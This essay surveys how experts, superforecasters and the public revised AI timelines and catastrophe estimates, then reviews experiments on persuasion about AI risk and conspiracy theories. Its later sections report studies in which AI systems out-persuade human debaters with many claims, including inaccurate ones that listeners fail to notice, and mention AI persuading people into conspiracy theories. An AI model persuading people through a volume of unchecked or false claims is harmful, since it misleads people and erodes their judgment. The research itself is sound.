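Researchers could measure the effect of a record directly by showing readers the same forecast of extinction, telling a randomly chosen half how accurate the forecaster has been, and comparing how much each half's views change. Morris writes that FRI wants to do something related, asking tournament participants to revise their long-range forecasts once they know how the short-run questions turned out. The superforecasters who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance would then have to say whether being wrong about it changes their forecasts for 2100.

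## How forecasts moved as AI advanced

FRI has already asked a different group from the tournament's participants one long-range question twice. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer monthly surveys about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project was set up because few researchers had systematically mapped what these groups believe and why. The respondents for *Wave 2* (2025) were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

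The repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Panelists give a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. Each person's expected impact is the average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities. For example, someone who gives levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has an expected impact of 7.5.

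LEAP first asked this in the summer of 2025 and asked it again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Mean in mid-2025 | Mean in April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
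| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are the same people, so newcomers can't have produced the rise. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, and the superforecasters ended almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

Most participants changed their forecasts very little, with 74% staying within one point of their first answer. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If these larger changes averaged 1.5 points in each direction, they added only about 0.06 points to the overall mean (a net 4% of participants times 1.5), and most of the increase came from many small upward revisions. Some of the larger changes may also be noise, since participants in the 2023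 debate gave quite different answers when they forecast nearly the same question twice.

Small revisions changed which level people considered most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so AI could reach level 9 by ending most diseases or by ending civilization. In the same 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The superforecasters, who were the most optimistic group, had also raised their impact forecasts the most, so that change is not evidence of growing alarm.

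### A risk question without an earlier answer

LEAP asked directly about danger in its next survey, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and panelists answered it for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by then. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

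| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panelists with otherwise different views agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would grow so large, because they thought smaller ones would probably prompt governments to act first.

FRI gives no earlier answers to this question, so these figures can't show a change, but later surveys can be compared with them. The 2022 tournament used the same threshold, and its AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% without assuming anything about the speed of progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even for rapid progress. But the two groups are different, and many in the tournament had ties to effective altruism, so the comparison is not evidence that experts have become less worried. FRI's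 *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, which was about benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. People who come to expect rapid progress therefore have reason to raise their forecasts of both harm and benefit.

The two rows of the table also suggest how much a change in timelines should change an estimate of risk. Someone who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and an 80% chance of slow progress, ignoring anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 40% would raise the risk only to 5.2%. Doing this calculation for the panel requires its probability of rapid progress. FRI appeared to have published that figure in November 2025, but the question had asked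 for something else.

### Forecasting what other panelists will say

FRI asked LEAP panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". FRI's first LEAP report presented this figure as the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030, but a critic noticed that the panelists had not given a probability.

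Three people could all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. Ana thinks rapid progress will be obvious if it happens, so she gives a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does. Ben expects an unclear outcome and is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so he sees no chance of a majority. Carla gives almost a 46% chance that a bare majority chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects that nobody will. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability of a majority from zero to just under 46%. Panelists may also choose "rapid" because it is the closest of three descriptions, without thinking that everything in it came true.

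The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a blogger who writes as titotal discussed the error with it. Both now describe the 23% as a forecast of what panelists will say. Titotal later published a detailed explanation of the error. Asking about a vote was sensible because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", and a vote can at least settle the question. But a forecast of that vote can't serve as the missing probability in the risk calculation.

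In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming more than half do agree, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

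Assuming that most of the panel would agree this century that AGI exists, the median expert gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These figures leave out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. With that included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 rather than 2050. AGI could also exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it did.

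### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), its questions have stayed nearly identical. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Another asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%:

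| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey gave 2061 for every task, so the forecast hardly moved in six years and then moved twelve years earlier in one. In the latest survey the two columns are 56 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts this gap among the framing effects that limit such surveys. The change of wording made eleven times as much difference as the fourteen months between the last two surveys. The forecasts in both columns moved earlier, though, so the direction doesn't depend on the wording.

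AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers each time, so its results can't show how many individuals changed their minds. For the latest survey, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and it analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the top AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, but they predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

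The AI Impacts surveys are the one series in which timelines and risk estimates both moved. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

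The median doubled while the mean rose by only an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift can move the median from one to the other. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across all versions of the question. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean is therefore a better guide than the median, and by that measure opinion changed modestly.

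The question also has no deadline, so someone who moves the arrival of powerful AI from 2047 to 2042 needn't think a catastrophe is more likely, unless the lost five years matter for making AI safe. Shorter timelines therefore don't necessarily explain the higher estimates. Researchers may have come to see AI as more dangerous, or those who answered may have been more worried to begin with.

### The revisions of *AI 2027*

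The *AI 2027* team revises its forecasts several times a year and explains why. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI does AI research) had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. The scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year.

In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before full automation. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo also thought events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and now predicted "around 2030".

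By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They relied mostly on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had improved its method, and new models had continued the fast trend. Both forecasters had previously said the horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months and Lifland every four and a half.

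Kokotajlo also lowered his bar for an automated coder, from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on one-year tasks, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI reaches the lower bar about six months sooner (log₂ 3 × 4 = 6.3). So roughly a third of his total shift came from a new judgment about what coding requires, although the full model is more complicated than this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and they called this a serious weakness of the method. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their timelines became slightly shorter.

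The largest revision came in November. On November 5, after eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* puts the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so that help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

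Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this very unexpected. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given so large an acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

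If METR is right, a surprise of this size should change a forecast a lot. But METR would not have been surprised by any true figure from 1.3 to 3, and the public can't check its reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Several simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

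The blogger Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who revised their timelines after METR's report were making up for a failure to update earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the acceleration. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about people who can see evidence coming but wait for it to arrive before they update. The complaint is partly fair, but AI companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, so confirmation from an outsider did give people some reason to update. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

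### Why other forecasts moved later

On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028. Kokotajlo was moving his dates earlier during part of that time, which doesn't necessarily mean that either he or the Metaculus forecasters misread the news.

A forecast date can move later without anyone becoming more skeptical. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening each year, the median date is about two years away. If a year passes without the event and the forecaster still thinks the chance is 30% a year, the median is again about two years away, so the date has moved a year later. For the same reason, a median that stays at 2028 for a year is a sign that forecasters have come to expect faster progress.

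Resolution rules can have a similar effect, because an event may come close to meeting them and still not count. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

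Definitions of AGI differ even more. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% of them thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is much less demanding than LEAP's definition, which requires an AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A researcher could therefore consistently think that AGI already exists by Cybernews's definition but is 24 years away by LEAP's.

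People who use the same measure can also get different dates from small changes in the assumed trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that METR's horizon would double every 170 days, which put month-long tasks at 80% reliability four years away. With a four-month doubling time, the same calculation gives less than three years. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so the direction of change depends on which two months a reader compares.

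### Whether forecasters underestimated progress again

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI's scores on several standard tests. LEAP's panelists, a different group, made a similar mistake in late 2025 when they forecast the best score AI would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

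The error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. According to a note under FRI's account, the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved at least one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the total for all AI systems by two. Still, the median expert had expected five for 2030.

In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. With more than seven months left in the year, that was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two.

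The panel forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every 216 days. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* gives an average of 212 days between 2019 and 2025. The panel's forecast matches this long-run trend almost exactly but doesn't reflect the faster growth since 2024. If growth continued at the forecast rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median superforecaster expected that in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

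People closer to the subject were also too cautious about 2026. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

But forecasters don't always err in this direction. Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, and the AI Digest respondents came close on most tests of AI ability that year. The *AI 2027* forecasters then lengthened their timelines, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would accelerate research. That acceleration surprised them in November 2026. Always expecting more progress than they forecast would therefore have helped in 2026 but not in 2025. FRI hopes to identify the panelists who did best on questions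 like the programming test, and then see what they believe about other topics.

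## Experiments with talks, readings and AI conversations

LEAP's panelists and the *AI 2027* team followed the news while they revised their forecasts, so nobody can separate the effect of events from the effect of arguments. Experiments can better isolate the effect of arguments by asking people for their opinions just before and right after a talk, a text or a conversation. Most participants in these experiments had thought much less about AI risk than the committed forecasters whose views hardly changed over eight weeks of debate.

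### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

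The main question was the one AI Impacts had asked AI researchers about extinction or a severe loss of human power, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 of them answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In all, 29 people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed where they were. Familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

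| Had heard about AI risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The wide ranges make individual changes hard to judge. A move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

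Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This number depends only on the 35 people who changed their answers. It compares the assumption that each of them had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up with the assumption that each had an even chance:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

That is strong evidence that the upward movement wasn't a coincidence. It doesn't show whether AI is dangerous or what about the evening changed people's views.

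The lack of a control group matters mainly because it makes social pressure hard to rule out. People who answer the same question twice in an evening may change their answers at random, but random changes would go up and down about equally often. The audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI could kill everyone, and some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous survey. A comparison group that heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite would have helped.

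The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was about ten times the 5% that the researchers gave in 2023, when the question didn't assume unimpeded development. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the average rise is too high. The surveys ended that evening, so they can't show whether the rise lasted a week.

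One of the study's two authors was the speaker and the other was the moderator. That is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but less of a reason to doubt its counts. The authors acknowledge most of its other weaknesses.

Before the talk, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates. Those who knew the subject well may have moved less because they had already taken Soares's arguments into account. But people reported their familiarity only after the event, and those surprised by the talk might have been more inclined to say they had known little. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to the objections, such as the idea that models trained on human data are better placed to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI.

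An audience vote is even weaker evidence. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. The audience voted before and after, and the skeptics' share rose slightly. A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is, and the less popular side has more people to win over. Suppose 70 of 100 listeners agree with a motion, and each side converts one in ten of its opponents. The motion gains three supporters and loses seven, so its support falls to 66 even though both sides were equally persuasive.

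### Four texts for AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used random assignment to compare arguments. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short text and rated the statements again. One text was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and summarized the worry that an AI's aims may not match human ones. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential warning that is mostly about other technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and described a vivid scenario set in the near future.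 For comparison, some participants read a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and was about preventing malicious uses of AI.

Readers became slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts had similar effects, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. Field thinks the readers' resistance may reflect settled worldviews and some defensiveness.

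Some texts may persuade more than others, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly. With groups that small, a comparison between two texts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. That would be a large effect for a text that takes less than five minutes to read, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

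Field also found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Of those who did, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people. Of those who knew the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the research.

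The opposite explanation is at least as plausible, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from a single fellowship program, know the terms and are much more worried than the rest of the sample, so they may account for part of the pattern. The relationship is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

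Other evidence counts against unfamiliarity as the main cause. The skeptics in the 2023 debate could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk at 0.12%. In the Harvard audience, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk.

### Headlines, dates and slogans for the public

Researchers have tested shorter messages on many more people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Some critics had argued that debating extinction distracts people from present problems such as biased systems. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age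 of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human.

The participants were still much more concerned about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi concludes that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or". According to the review, institutions might still be distracted even if individuals aren't, because funding and regulators' attention are limited. The findings also leave open whether headlines change risk estimates, since a headline can make people care more about a danger without making them think it is more likely.

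Forecasts of when AI will arrive had even less effect in an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Three randomly chosen groups each read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group did not. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts, taken together, increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but earlier dates generally didn't increase it more than later ones. The forecasts didn't change support for retraining programs, limits on automation or a universal basic income.

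UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* helps explain this. Reading a forecast with a shorter timeline did not meaningfully change when participants themselves expected job losses. Participants who read a forecast of 2026 kept their own timelines, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had believed it. It does suggest that just telling people a date is a poor way to change their timelines.

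Some campaigners have concluded that warnings of extinction don't work on the public at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of such a disaster.

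Their test didn't examine any of those explanations or measure how likely participants thought extinction was, before or after reading the messages. Someone could think extinction quite likely and still find unemployment a better reason to sign a petition. The ranking helps campaigners choose which message to lead with, but it doesn't show that the other messages failed to change beliefs.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

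The most detailed evidence on why arguments change minds comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A language model restated the theory, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI that argued against it, and rated it again. Across two experiments with 2,193 people in total, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

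| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| 1 | Much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| 1 | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI avoids evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
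| 2 | Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the model told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Most people whose belief had fallen mentioned facts and logic when Costello and colleagues asked what had persuaded them.

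The instructions for that version ruled out reasoning as well as facts, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more. It could also have missed moderate differences between the other versions, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard effect.

People who had often heard counterarguments to their theory changed their minds about as much as people who hadn't. In the Harvard audience, by contrast, newcomers changed their minds most. Perhaps the AI could find evidence that was new even to believers who had heard many counterarguments, because it answered the reasons each person gave. But people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their minds less, and the skeptics FRI recruited for its debate fit that description.

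### Whether persuasion follows the truth

The AI in these experiments mostly argued against false theories, so the results can't show whether its facts persuaded people because they were true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion on British policy questions, on which people can reasonably disagree. AI systems and human persuaders each argued for an assigned position in text conversations, and the people they tried to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

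AI moved listeners 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the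 share of its claims that were inaccurate.

In the conspiracy study, much shorter replies worked as well as long ones, which seems to conflict with this result. But those shorter replies still contained about 18 claims per conversation, more than the restricted AI made, though the two teams may not have counted claims in the same way. Restricting the AI also reduced its effect by 4.2 points, a difference too small for the conspiracy study to detect reliably.

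Together, the two studies suggest that people respond to factual claims whether or not the claims are correct. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite other experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. So a conversation with AI can make someone's beliefs more accurate, but this depends heavily on what developers and users have told the AI to argue and how accurate its claims are.

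The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the 6.4-point rise at Harvard faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, about one point would remain. Reductions in conspiracy beliefs may last longer, since an earlier study by Costello and colleagues found that they had changed little after two months, though that is a much shorter follow-up.

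### From conspiracy theories to AI risk

An 11-point change in belief would also correspond to a much smaller change, in percentage points, in a dispute about very small probabilities. In the first experiment, belief fell from 80.5% to 69.6% among participants who had the standard conversation, which divided the odds by 1.8. A change of the same strength would raise a skeptic's estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.18%, or lower a concerned person's from 25% to 16%. The rise at Harvard multiplied the odds by 1.3. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3.

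These comparisons are rough, because averages don't convert exactly into odds and confidence in a conspiracy theory isn't a forecast. Still, the committed forecasters were less unusual than their tiny changes in percentage points suggest.

The kind of evidence available is a bigger obstacle. Someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave can learn that it had a rod along its top edge. Few disputes about AI catastrophe have an answer like that. A well-informed model could, for example, correct mistakes about what an AI system did in a test, but it would have to rely more on analogies and chains of reasoning to address whether a far more powerful system would turn against people. The skeptics in the 2023 debate already distrusted those kinds of argument.

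People may also be more suspicious of a persuader when a question has no settled answer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI. Some first read a warning that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%. In the conspiracy study, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference.

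The warnings were worded differently, and the paper by Orchinik and Rand has not yet been peer reviewed. But they raise the possibility that warnings affect political attitudes more than factual beliefs, because contested political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. AI risk does too, so readers who learn that an argument about it comes from a committed advocate, for or against, might discount the argument heavily even if all its facts are right.

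Researchers could test this directly by having an AI argue to one randomly chosen group that the risk of catastrophe is high, argue to another that it is low, and discuss something unrelated with a third. They would need to ask for estimates on a scale that can distinguish 0.1% from 1%, and ask again months later. If both arguments moved people equally far in opposite directions, the persuasion would reflect the AI's instructions more than the merits of either case. Even if one argument moved people much further, that might only mean that the model had more material to draw on for that side. The choice of model would also matter, because developers can decide which positions their systems will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and AI companies have a stake in how dangerous the public thinks AI is.

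## When experts give up a prediction and when they explain it away

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock watched American political advisers misjudge the Soviet Union. Liberals were sure that President Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives that the Soviet system was permanent. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the system later collapsed, both sides explained away their mistakes. In a public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

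The same could happen in arguments about AI. The participants in FRI's 2023 debate named events that would change their estimates, but most of those events can't be settled until 2030. Tetlock's studies of political experts continued after the outcomes of their predictions were known, so they show how people respond to the results.

### How far experts moved when they were wrong

Before an event, Tetlock asked experts how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work. He also asked how likely an outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct. From these three numbers, Bayes' rule gives how much an expert's confidence should change if the outcome occurs. Tetlock reported early results in 1999 and again in a 2002 chapter, both times under the title *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*.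 His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* draws on almost 20 years of forecasts.

*Expert Political Judgment* places experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, to foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. According to LeCompte's review of the book, when their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required and foxes by 59%. When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%.

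Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory. The theory gives an event an 80% chance, and the rival theory gives it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the odds on the theory fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Applying Tetlock's percentages gives:

| Confidence in the theory | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 94% | 50% |
| Fox | 88% | 62% |
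| Hedgehog | 91% | 74% |

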